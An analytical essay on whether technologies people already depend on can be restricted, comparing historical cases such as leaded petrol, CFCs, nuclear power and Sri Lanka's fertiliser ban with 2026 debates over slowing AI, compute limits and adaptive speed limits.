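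Trump gave rivalry with China and doubt about the danger as his reasons for refusing to slow AI development. In the remarks Business Day quotes, he did not mention jobs, growth or share prices. He may have had them in mind, since AI accounted for about a third of American growth in early 2026 and a much larger share of the stock market's value. But someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would refuse to slow down even if the economy did not depend on AI.

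Rivalry with China can also be a reason to restrict AI. The same administration had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June partly because it feared that China's military would use them. Its concern about China led it to favour limiting who could use American models, but to oppose limiting how fast American companies could improve them. Amodei tried to address the worry about slowing American companies by combining his proposal with tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. This did not satisfy everyone who shared that worry, and Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

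The tighter controls also gave China a reason to object. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China objected to the terms but did not refuse to discuss the risks. After Trump met President Xi Jinping later in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, and the American side announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios and Reuters reported.

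Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave a different reason, arguing that companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe. He cited Meta's delay of Muse, which it had made without asking its rivals to do the same. His argument works best for harms that fall on a company's own customers or reputation, and less well where the company would bear only a small part of the damage, as the makers of leaded petrol did.

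There is more evidence that the debate affected share prices than that share prices were a stated reason for refusing restrictions. Nazareth named the prospect of tighter regulation as one cause of November's fall in the American market. Before that, fear of regulation had not stopped AI companies from seeking money at higher valuations. Bloomberg reported in late September, more than two weeks after Amodei's essay, that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. If investors come to see regulation as a major threat, politicians will have a stronger financial reason to avoid it than they had in September.

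### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

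The reported terms cover how companies supervise their work but not how quickly they develop new models. The outside auditors resemble the embedded evaluators Amodei wanted, but his would work inside companies permanently and report incidents. The accord does little to solve the coordination problem that Axios described, because a company that breaks its promises faces no legal penalty. But it let Trump respond to public concern while keeping his promise, repeated that day, never to "stifle" AI.

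### What the public wants

Americans have not become noticeably more relaxed about AI as they have used it more. The Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent were more concerned than excited about it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 50 per cent in 2025. Most of the increase had happened by 2023, and concern changed little as chatbots spread rapidly after that.

In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, about 80 per cent of Americans chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant slower development, over developing AI quickly with fewer rules. Nine per cent chose the faster option.

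That majority must have included many users of generative AI. If half of adults were using it at the time, which is close to other estimates, non-users could account for at most 50 of the 80 percentage points. The other 30 would have to come from users, so at least 60 per cent of users would have chosen the rules.

However, the question made regulation sound like a small sacrifice, because slower development only means waiting for something better. Respondents did not have to consider losing a tool they already used. The French similarly supported action on climate change in general but rebelled against a higher price for diesel. The Gallup result is good evidence that voters would accept slower development, but not that they would accept a ban on ChatGPT.

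### Local limits on data centres

Towns have gone further than national governments, because data centres bring them noise, heavy demand for power and water, and few permanent jobs. In August 2025 St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. The same month Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large project linked to Amazon. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American developments that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

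This total exaggerates the effect on AI because delayed projects may still go ahead and rejected ones can move. The developer in Tucson, for example, continued with its plans outside the city. Local limits therefore raise the cost of building data centres more than they reduce the number built. They would restrict AI nationally only if so many places adopted them that companies ran out of suitable sites.

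Ireland shows that such limits can last even in a country that relies heavily on technology companies for tax revenue. Data centres used 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. The grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin several years earlier because it feared shortages, but existing centres kept running. In December 2025 the energy regulator opened the way for new connections on stricter terms, requiring large data centres to provide enough generating or storage capacity to match their demand.

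### State laws and the federal response

California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may develop one.

Opponents of AI regulation have tried to stop the states from acting at all. In July 2025 the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to block state regulation of AI. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The size of the Senate vote suggests that the industry's growing economic importance had not yet given it control of Congress, though many senators were also defending states' right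 to make their own laws.

### Europe's delay

The European Union postponed its AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers. The rules require companies to manage the risks of these systems, keep records and make sure that people can oversee them. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. A law that entered into force six days earlier delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

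When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Some countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to reduce compliance costs and help European companies compete. The missing standards are a reason to wait until companies know what the law requires, but the concern about costs would remain after the standards were finished and could become a reason for further delay.

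Neither reason implies that Europeans could not manage without high-risk AI. Companies could have kept using it under supervision once the duties applied, so the delay mainly spared them paperwork and the cost of changing their systems. As with Europe's limit on new petrol cars, politicians changed the rule before it took effect, in response to costs companies expected.

From 2 December 2026, the same law also bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. European governments were thus willing to tighten some rules on AI while postponing others. These bans were easier to adopt because they threatened few legitimate businesses and took nothing useful away from ordinary users.

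## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The number of people who use a technology is a poor guide to how hard it is to restrict, since governments have ended the use of products that nearly everyone bought and failed to limit others that hardly anyone had tried. The cases also differ in when the difficulty arises. A government may never adopt a limit, as with the pace of AI development in the United States. It may adopt one but take decades to carry it out fully, as with leaded petrol, or impose one abruptly and be unable to keep it in place, as with Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban.

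| Case | Use when restriction was tried | Substitute | Who bore most of the cost | Notice | Duration | Exemptions and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US, 1925 | On sale for about two years | Benzene and ethanol blends | Ethyl and its owners | None | Over nine months | Sales resumed in 1926 |
| Leaded petrol, US, from 1973 | About nine-tenths of petrol | Unleaded petrol, after refinery investment | Refiners, especially small ones | Published schedule, later postponed | 23 years | Aircraft, boats, racing cars and farm equipment exempt; road ban held |
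| CFC sprays, US, 1978 | Over half of American CFC use | Other gases, pumps and sticks, often cheaper | CFC producers | Months | Six months | Some medical and technical sprays exempt; ban held |
| CFCs in refrigeration, rich countries | Most homes | Still in development in 1987 | Buyers, a little each | Treaty schedule from 1987 | About nine years | Recycled gas lawful; production ban held |
| Methyl bromide, California strawberries | Common on one crop | Partial, and limited by state rules | Growers | About seven years | 11 years past the 2005 deadline | Yearly exemptions until 2016; quarantine use continues |
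| Coal power, Britain | Two-fifths of electricity in 2012 | Gas, wind and lower demand | Plant owners and bill payers | Nine years | 12 years | Some plants on standby for one winter; ended in 2024 |
| Russian gas, Germany, 2022 | 55 per cent of gas supply | Other suppliers and saving | Industry, households and taxpayers | None | About three months | Russia, not Germany, ended the supply |
| Fuel tax rise, France, 2018 | Most drivers | Few outside cities | Drivers | Rates planned to 2022 | Never took effect | Tax still at its 2018 level |
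| New petrol and diesel cars, EU | About 86 per cent of new cars in 2024 | Electric cars, many at a higher price | Carmakers | 12 years | Not yet in force | Lawmakers are considering a weaker limit |
| Nuclear power, Germany, 2011 | About a quarter of electricity | Coal, gas and lower exports | People breathing coal pollution; reactor owners | None for eight reactors, up to 11 years for nine | 12 years | Short extension in 2023; closures held |
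| Nuclear power, Japan, 2011 | About 30 per cent of electricity | Imported gas, coal and oil | Electricity customers | None | 14 months | 15 of 33 operable reactors back by January 2026 |
| Fertiliser, Sri Lanka, 2021 | About nine farmers in ten | Compost, for about 15 per cent of the nitrogen rice got from urea | Farmers | Two weeks | Under seven months | Government abandoned the ban |
| Plutonium separation, Japan, 1977 | One finished plant, not yet running | Fresh uranium | Japan's nuclear programme | None | 11 years of limits | Plant opened; US gave advance consent in 1988 |
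| Plutonium separation, South Korea, 1976 | Plant on order | Fresh uranium | South Korean government | None | Months | South Korea cancelled the purchase |
| Encryption exports, US, 1992–2000 | Few users at first | Weaker encryption | Software companies | Controls already in force | Eight years | Banks exempt; government lifted most limits |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | On sale for three days | Older models | Anthropic | None | 18 days | Government lifted the order after new safeguards |
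| Pace of frontier AI, US, 2026 | 22 per cent of firms use AI | Existing models | Investors and AI companies | No limit adopted | None | Voluntary accord |

### Need, substitutes and finished equipment

The effects of dependence and of substitutes are hard to test separately, because how much people depend on a technology already reflects what could replace it. It helps to ask first how much people need a service, and then how well something else can provide it. Need alone explains little, since people need electricity far more than strawberries, but Britain stopped using coal power on schedule while California's strawberry growers kept using methyl bromide for eleven years past the deadline.

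The strongest evidence that substitutes matter is the contrast between spray cans and refrigerators. The same companies sold the same CFCs for both uses in the same country, and the harm to the ozone layer was the same. The United States banned CFC sprays about 18 years before CFC production for refrigeration ended. The difference in available substitutes explains only part of that gap, because the delay had other causes too.

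Similarly, Sri Lanka's government banned two insecticides without harming harvests because farmers had good alternatives, but it could not sustain a ban on fertiliser, for which they had none. The currency crisis made this second ban harder to manage, but compost would have fallen far short of replacing fertiliser even in a good year.

Attempts to restrict a technology can fail even when a substitute exists, as happened with leaded petrol in 1925. Substitutes can also be scarce because the technology has not been restricted, as was the case with CFCs.

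Japan and South Korea provide the most direct test of whether a technology is easier to restrict before it takes hold. Japan kept its finished plant while South Korea gave up the one it had ordered, but Japan's importance as an ally may explain the difference. Better evidence comes from within Japan, which started its finished plant but postponed those it had not yet built. This suggests that finished equipment strengthens resistance to restriction even before anyone uses what it makes.

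Germany and Japan show how the cost of a substitute affects whether a restriction lasts. Both were rich countries that closed reactors after the Fukushima accident. The closures barely affected German electricity prices, but Japan had to keep paying for imported fuel, and its governments soon wanted to restart the reactors. The type of closure also mattered, because German law ordered reactors to close permanently, while Japan left many of its reactors idle and could still reopen them.

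### Organised losers and visible harm

Small groups that face large losses are good at winning delays and exemptions, but less good at stopping a restriction that another organised group wants. Small American refineries lost their looser lead limits once large refiners wanted the exemption to end, and companies that used CFCs lost a powerful ally once DuPont expected to sell the replacements.

People who lose from a restriction can block it even when they are numerous and poorly organised. French drivers had no trade association to fight the fuel tax, but a protest that spread within weeks stopped it. Concentrated costs explain why the strawberry exemption lasted so long much better than they explain why France dropped the tax.

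Visible harm seems to matter most when governments decide whether to act. Within months of the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's coalition reversed its own decision to extend reactor lives, although Germany still relied on nuclear power as much as before and had the same spare coal plants. France kept its reactors, which supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. Greater dependence may explain the difference, but French voters had also long been more comfortable with nuclear power.

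Once a restriction is in force, the losses it causes can become more visible than the harm it prevents. This happened with Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban, when people could see crops failing. The losses from Germany's nuclear phase-out were harder to see, and few Germans noticed the deaths from extra coal smoke. Visible harm also matters in winning support for a restriction, but CFC sprays are an exception. The United States banned them before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, because giving them up required so little sacrifice that a plausible theory was enough.

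The table has too few cases to test these four explanations properly. If each explanation is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, almost as many as the table has rows. The closely matched comparisons therefore deserve more weight than any count of successes and failures.

### Do predicted costs prove too high?

Nobody can observe how much users depend on a technology before it is restricted, so politicians have to rely on forecasts, often from companies that the restriction would hurt. Several of these forecasts greatly overestimated the damage, including industry's predictions about German gas and DuPont's warning about ending CFCs by 1996. Economists have checked whether such errors are typical.

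The best-known check of regulators' cost forecasts is *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000). It compared American and foreign agencies' forecasts of the direct cost of 28 rules, mostly on pollution and safety at work, with later estimates of their actual cost. It counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate was within 25 per cent of it or within the agency's stated range of error. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

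Total cost is the cost per unit, such as a factory or a tonne of pollution, multiplied by the number of units. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all, but half of them ignore the rule. The actual cost is $10 million, half the forecast, even though the agency was right about what it costs a factory to comply. Half the expected benefit is also lost.

Mistakes of this kind explain much of the result. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), an earlier version covering 25 rules, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace safety agency forecast unit costs too high for six rules, too low for six and accurately for seven. Industry spent much less than expected on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. A ban on the weedkiller dinoseb saved money after the government let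 farmers use another weedkiller, paraquat, instead. A low final cost can therefore result from an exemption rather than from users easily managing without the product.

Other forecasts were too high because people adapted. In the 1970s officials expected that a strict limit on one chemical in cattle would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three cows. In 1986 nobody could make HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioners in place of a CFC. Agencies overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules that used taxes, fees or tradable permits, perhaps because such rules let companies look for the cheapest method. Harrington and colleagues lacked the data to judge the estimate for the eighth rule, which limited lead in petrol.

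Delays complicate these comparisons. Companies may warn that a rule would be ruinous, win a delay, and use it to find a cheaper method. Their warning then looks exaggerated, but an immediate rule might have cost roughly what they predicted. Harrington and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A cheap phase-out is therefore weak evidence that an overnight ban would also have been cheap.

Simpson (2011) cautions in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that most forecasts can be too high even if forecasters are right on average. For example, if nine rules cost $80 million each and a tenth costs $280 million, the average is $100 million. A forecaster who predicts $100 million for every rule is too high in nine cases out of ten but gets the total right. Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost is also misleading. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or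 $150 million, a forecast of $100 million is correct on average, yet the average ratio is 1.33.

Simpson, an economist at the Environmental Protection Agency, tried a test that avoids both problems and found no clear evidence that cost forecasts were biased. He had only 18 usable rules, just one of them from his own agency, so the test could easily have missed a real bias. The errors were large, with predicted costs ranging from about a fifth of the later estimate to 11 times as much, and he suggests that the forecasts may be inaccurate rather than biased.

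Other surveys also find a weaker tendency to overestimate costs than the original survey did. Simpson reports that in 2005 the White House budget office found 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 accurate. Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) reviewed 34 comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. One large error was an underestimate. The government required fuel companies to use more biofuel and expected advanced kinds to become available, but they arrived late. In 2013 the price of the credits that companies used to comply rose as much as 1,400 per cent above the agency's estimate of the cost. That price is an upper limit on the true cost and partly reflected speculation, but the case shows the risk of a rule that relies on a substitute that does not yet exist.

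Agencies often fail to predict how companies will comply with rules. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 environmental rules and found that companies complied with ten of the rules differently than expected. Whether an agency overestimated a rule's cost can also depend on which of its forecasts is used. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1986 analysis generally overestimated the cost of limiting CFCs, while its 1988 revision was more accurate.

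The forecasts discussed so far were made by governments. Industry forecasts are probably worse, because companies gain from exaggerating costs. Simpson describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges in which industry's forecast was more than double the later cost figure in 11 of 12 cases. But Harrington and colleagues point out that some of the later figures in that research were also forecasts.

Governments have reasons to underestimate what their rules will cost, including officials' optimism about their own rules, ideology and the influence of special interests (Federal Reserve note, 2025). Forecasts of what AI rules will cost are already in dispute. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that official figures are too low because language models predict much higher ones. But the models' figures are also forecasts, so the comparison cannot establish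 which are closer to the real cost.

The research justifies scepticism when an industry says the economy cannot do without its product, but it provides no standard discount for such claims. It also offers little evidence about sudden withdrawal, because most of the rules left the underlying activity legal and required companies to do it more cleanly. The studies counted mainly direct spending and left out effects such as lost innovation. A better check on a claim of dependence is to ask what each group of users would switch to, how soon, and whether anyone has already tried it. Sri Lanka's government could not answer those questions for fertiliser. Germany had better answers for gas than its industrialists admitted.

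### The cases people remember

Famous cases are not a fair sample, partly because governments are more likely to attempt a restriction when they expect it to work. In a hypothetical set of 100 harmful technologies in wide use, governments might try to restrict the 20 that are easiest to replace and succeed with 15. A historian who studied only those attempts would find a success rate of 75 per cent, although 85 of the 100 technologies remained unrestricted. Studying only famous disputes can instead lead historians to underestimate success, because restrictions that work quietly cause no mass protests and few books are written about them.

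Technologies that people abandon early are easy to forget. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys many of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). They include an American scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries considered or began. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they rarely see what nobody built. When they do hear of an abandoned project, they may assume it could never have worked.

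Maas's survey is good evidence that not every powerful technology is inevitable. It is much weaker evidence about technologies that people already depend on, because hardly anyone relied on projects such as putting copper needles in orbit. Some projects also ended because of cost or bureaucratic rivalry rather than concern about harm. Maas notes that AI lacks features that made restraint easier, such as a long wait before a project becomes profitable.

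One of his examples, Japan's restrictions on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, did follow wide use, since Japanese armies had fought with guns in the sixteenth century. But the restrictions then lasted through generations of peace, which left people with much less need of guns.

Besides nuclear power, AI Impacts has studied geoengineering. Its best-known form would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The group estimates its potential benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a thousandth of that amount in costs, though the benefits are uncertain because nobody has done it. Opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments. Another case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner,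 but the first one for covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Neither case involved taking away something people already used, and it is unclear who gave up a profit. Most of the gain from a cooler planet would go to the public. A vaccine maker that finished a month earlier would have saved lives but might not have earned much more, because demand was not changing that quickly.

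For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts found candidate cases by brainstorming, asking others and searching related writing. Because the researchers were looking for restraint, their list can show that restraint is possible and suggest what causes it, but not how often people give in to technological temptations.

These cases suggest why an early restriction may last. Limiting use slows development, and an undeveloped technology attracts fewer supporters. Critics of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, which nobody can do without experiments. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that innovation usually happens in a few places with the right skills, money and laws, and often does not move elsewhere if regulation stops it there. Other countries can copy a technology much more easily once it exists, so on this argument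 preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread.

### Supersonic flight over land

The United States banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over its territory in 1973, three years before the British and French supersonic airliner Concorde began carrying passengers. A supersonic aircraft produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the government had tested the public's tolerance by flying military jets that produced more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City, and the test drew thousands of complaints.

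Passengers lost nothing they already had when the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, and ordinary jets could make the same journeys more slowly. No American manufacturer had a finished supersonic airliner to protect, because Congress had stopped funding Boeing's in 1971. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed and slow down near the coast.

Leaded petrol was also new when American officials considered stopping it, but that attempt failed, so timing alone cannot explain why the ban on supersonic flight succeeded. Everyone under the flight path could hear the boom, whereas slow lead poisoning was hard to detect. The lead additive was also already on sale, and its makers were American companies.

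The ban has lasted more than half a century, but in June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it and set a noise limit instead. By then American companies were developing new supersonic aircraft and engineers had found ways to make the boom quieter. A noise limit would have been a better rule from the start if the boom was the only concern. The 1973 rule restricted speed, so even a quieter aircraft could not fly at supersonic speed over land without special permission, and manufacturers had much less reason to reduce the boom.

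### What a better test would require

A fair test would begin with a list of technologies chosen without regard to what happened to them. The list could include every product that national science academies judged seriously harmful during a given period, whether or not governments tried to restrict it. Researchers would then record separately whether a government adopted a limit, how long the limit took to complete, and whether it lasted.

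They would also need a measure of dependence taken before each restriction by someone with no stake in the result. Measuring it afterwards risks circular reasoning, because researchers may conclude that people depended heavily on whatever a government failed to ban. Fraas and colleagues recommend that when agencies adopt a rule, they also plan how to evaluate it later, including what to measure and which data to collect.

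The exemptions under the Montreal Protocol may be the best existing material for such a test. They cover many uses of the same few chemicals, and technical panels gave an opinion on each. Researchers could compare how long each exemption lasted with the panel's opinion of the substitutes and with how well the users were organised. They would have to allow for bias, because the panels get much of their information from the users who want the exemption.

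## What the cases imply for governing AI and other dual-use technologies

A government could restrict AI by withdrawing systems that people already use, or by stopping companies from training more capable ones. Withdrawal takes away tools people have now, such as a programmer's assistant or the software a firm has built around a model. A halt to training leaves these in place but takes away the benefits people expect from future models, and undermines the share prices and loans that depend on those expectations.

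Expected benefits can be worth far more than present ones. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $10 billion a year and its investors want a return of 10 per cent. If they expect profits to stay level, the company is worth $100 billion. If they expect profits to grow by 8 per cent a year, it is worth $500 billion, because current profits need to provide only 2 percentage points of the return. A halt that ended this growth would reduce the company's value by $400 billion, even if it kept all its customers and its current profit. The real loss would probably be smaller, because more people could still start using the existing models.

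The historical cases suggest that people give up expected benefits more easily than present ones, but not always easily. Americans accepted a ban on supersonic airliners before any had carried passengers, while Sri Lanka could not sustain a ban on fertiliser already in use. But Japan fought for plutonium it did not yet need, and Europe's carmakers are resisting a limit that starts in 2035. A halt to AI training would let most users keep the benefits they already have, but organised companies and their lenders would oppose it, and savers would feel the fall in share prices as a loss.

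### Barnett's plan for keeping the option open

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks what could prevent governments from restraining AI later, if they came to think it necessary. The regime he considers would limit "compute", the amount of calculation used to train a model. Governments would forbid training above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermined the limit and check that other countries were complying. People could keep using existing models.

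The regime comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Barnett helped write. Training that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be illegal, and training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. H100s are widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Specialised uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

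Barnett describes fifteen obstacles to such a regime, in four groups, and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Owners evading chip monitoring |
| Weaker training limits | Better algorithms; new methods and gains from inference | Training across many small sites; failed limits on research | |
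| Dangerous models | Developing them; releasing them; releasing models that can operate and spread on their own | | |
| Politics | | Dependence and public support; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The five obstacles he considers almost impossible to reverse are all technical. In his account, dependence strengthens company lobbying and makes a dangerous model harder to deal with, but it has no direct effect on chips or algorithms. Governments could therefore lose control of AI even if few people relied on it. The ratings are his own judgement, but the history of leaded petrol, CFCs and British coal supports his view that dependence is difficult to reverse but not almost impossible.

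Barnett wants to limit training because it is much easier to detect than the use of a trained model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run the finished model. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

### Would keeping existing models lawful be enough?

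A ban on training would not freeze what AI can do, because companies can get better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer, as "reasoning" models do. Barnett accepts that governments might have to monitor inference too if this made existing models dangerous, but says very long runs may be practical only in large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching. Inspectors would then have to find out what customers were using the models for, however, so monitoring would begin to burden ordinary users as well as investors.

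Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the generous H100 speed estimated in Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), 16 of the chips would take about 15 months to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. After three years of threefold annual progress, they could train an equally capable model in about 17 days. With sixtyfold progress, they could do it in about a week after only one year. This is why Scher and his colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. They believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

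The allowance for existing models also assumes that those models are safe enough to keep. Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model includes one that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor. Amodei's account of AI helping to build its successors suggests that current models may already meet that definition. If they do, governments would have to monitor or withdraw products that people use, and the regime would lose its main political advantage. As AI improves, the allowance becomes more valuable to users but less safe. Barnett wants governments to prepare early for this reason, though he admits that nobody knows at what point models become dangerous.

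### When does waiting pay?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how fast a society should adopt a technology that would make many industries more productive but might cause a disaster. In their model, people learn over time whether a disaster is possible. If one happens, some of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back.

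Acemoglu and Lensman found that society should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster gradually, usually speeding up as the fear of disaster fades. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies adopt it too quickly when they do not bear all the harm. Applying the same rule to every industry helps, but is generally not enough to produce the best outcome.

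*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) points out that Acemoglu and Lensman's model includes only learning by waiting. People also learn by using a technology, which exposes them to the harm they are trying to understand. The paper's model includes both kinds of learning and assumes that a company can expand its use of the technology but never reduce it.

In a much simpler example, a technology could serve ten industries for 11 years. In each industry it is worth $10 million a year if safe and does $20 million of damage a year if harmful, with a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful. The average gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or $1 million a year for each industry, so adoption looks worthwhile, but industries that adopt the technology can never give it up.

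The best choice depends on how people learn. They might find out after a year simply because time has passed, or only after at least one industry has used the technology for a year. The table gives the average total gain in millions of dollars, assuming that the remaining industries adopt the technology only if it proves safe:

| Adoption in the first year | Time alone reveals the danger | Only use reveals the danger |
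|---|---|---|
| All ten industries | 110 | 110 |
| One industry | 641 | 641 |
| None | 700 | 577, with a one-industry trial in the second year |

Every industry should wait if time alone reveals the danger, but if only use reveals it, one industry should try the technology immediately while the others wait. Immediate adoption everywhere is the worst choice in both cases. But if industries could drop the technology as soon as they knew it was harmful, immediate adoption everywhere would be worth $710 million, slightly more than waiting. The case for delay in this example therefore depends entirely on the difficulty of abandoning the technology.

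A company that received all the gains but bore only a twentieth of the damage would instead choose immediate adoption everywhere, because it would expect $737 million from that and $704 million from starting with one industry. To prevent this, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on expansion that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In this example, the cap would be one industry in the first year, then ten if the technology proved safe.

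Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the right speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows and however much more eager it is than the public. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it ran the technology itself. A company keener to expand than society will stop short of that limit only if it sees a good reason for caution, which also benefits society. They also prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, no other rule offers the same guarantee without giving the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

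These results depend on assumptions that history only partly supports. Countries eventually gave up coal power and CFCs, so adoption is rarely irreversible. In the example, though, a slow exit is enough to favour waiting. If industries needed one more year to drop a harmful technology, immediate adoption would be worth $650 million, still less than the $700 million from waiting. How quickly the harm appears matters more. If it took seven years, immediate adoption would be slightly better, at $290 million against $280 million for waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also assumes a single company and a regulator that can enforce the cap, so it leaves out foreign rivals.

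### Designing restrictions that last

Japan's willingness in 1977 to postpone the plutonium plants it had not yet built is the best historical evidence for acting before dependence grows. Barnett recommends steps that would cost little now. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip production in a few places, develop ways to tell training from inference, and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. Rivals, especially the United States and China, would also begin sharing information with each other.

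The objection to acting early is that governments may restrict the wrong thing, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, though they think uncontrolled AI carries a greater risk of tyranny. And because Barnett cannot say when it will be too late, his argument for acting now would apply every year. Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct helps here, because a government can repeal a register of chips more easily than it can restart an industry it has closed.

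Governments have also done well by starting with the uses that people could most easily replace, such as CFC sprays. Starting with the most dangerous uses of AI is harder, because a dangerous use may also be valuable, as the dispute over Fable 5's ability to find software flaws showed. Governments may do better to limit who can use such a model, but then someone has to decide who qualifies.

A published schedule gives companies time to prepare, but also time to lobby. Barnett also warns that governments might stockpile chips before a ban. A fixed limit on AI training compute becomes weaker every year, much as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys did. To keep out the same models, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² in just over four years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or in about 13 months if they improve sixtyfold. A government could publish the rule for changing the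 limit instead of fixing the limits in advance, but companies would then find it harder to plan.

Some countries that expected to lose from a restriction have accepted it after receiving money for substitutes, as China and India did through the Multilateral Fund. Fully compensating AI investors would cost far more. If a halt to training cut OpenAI's reported $1.4 trillion valuation in half, its investors alone would lose $700 billion, nearly 3,000 times the $240 million that governments set aside for the fund's first three years. A promise to cover such losses would also encourage people to invest in projects that governments might later stop.

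Offering other countries a share of the benefits would be cheaper. Scher and colleagues suggest giving countries that join the agreement access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Vermeer similarly argues that an international AI agency should assure countries that they can benefit without building their own research programmes. But such promises are hard to believe because a supplier can suddenly change the rules, as American nuclear policy in the 1970s and the Fable order of June 2026 showed.

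Fallback systems reduce dependence on a technology without reducing its use. Germany and Japan had spare power stations to fall back on after Fukushima. For AI, the fallback is often a person who can still do the job, but the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that such skills may fade once people get used to AI.

Keeping those skills costs money. If AI saves a firm 10 per cent of its labour costs, doing a tenth of the work without AI gives up about 1 percentage point of that saving. Nobody knows whether a tenth would be enough practice, and a competitor that skips the practice can charge less. Regulators may therefore need to require it in hospitals, power grids and other services where failure would be dangerous. The practice would be useful even if governments never restricted AI, because computer systems break down.

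### The case against restricting AI early

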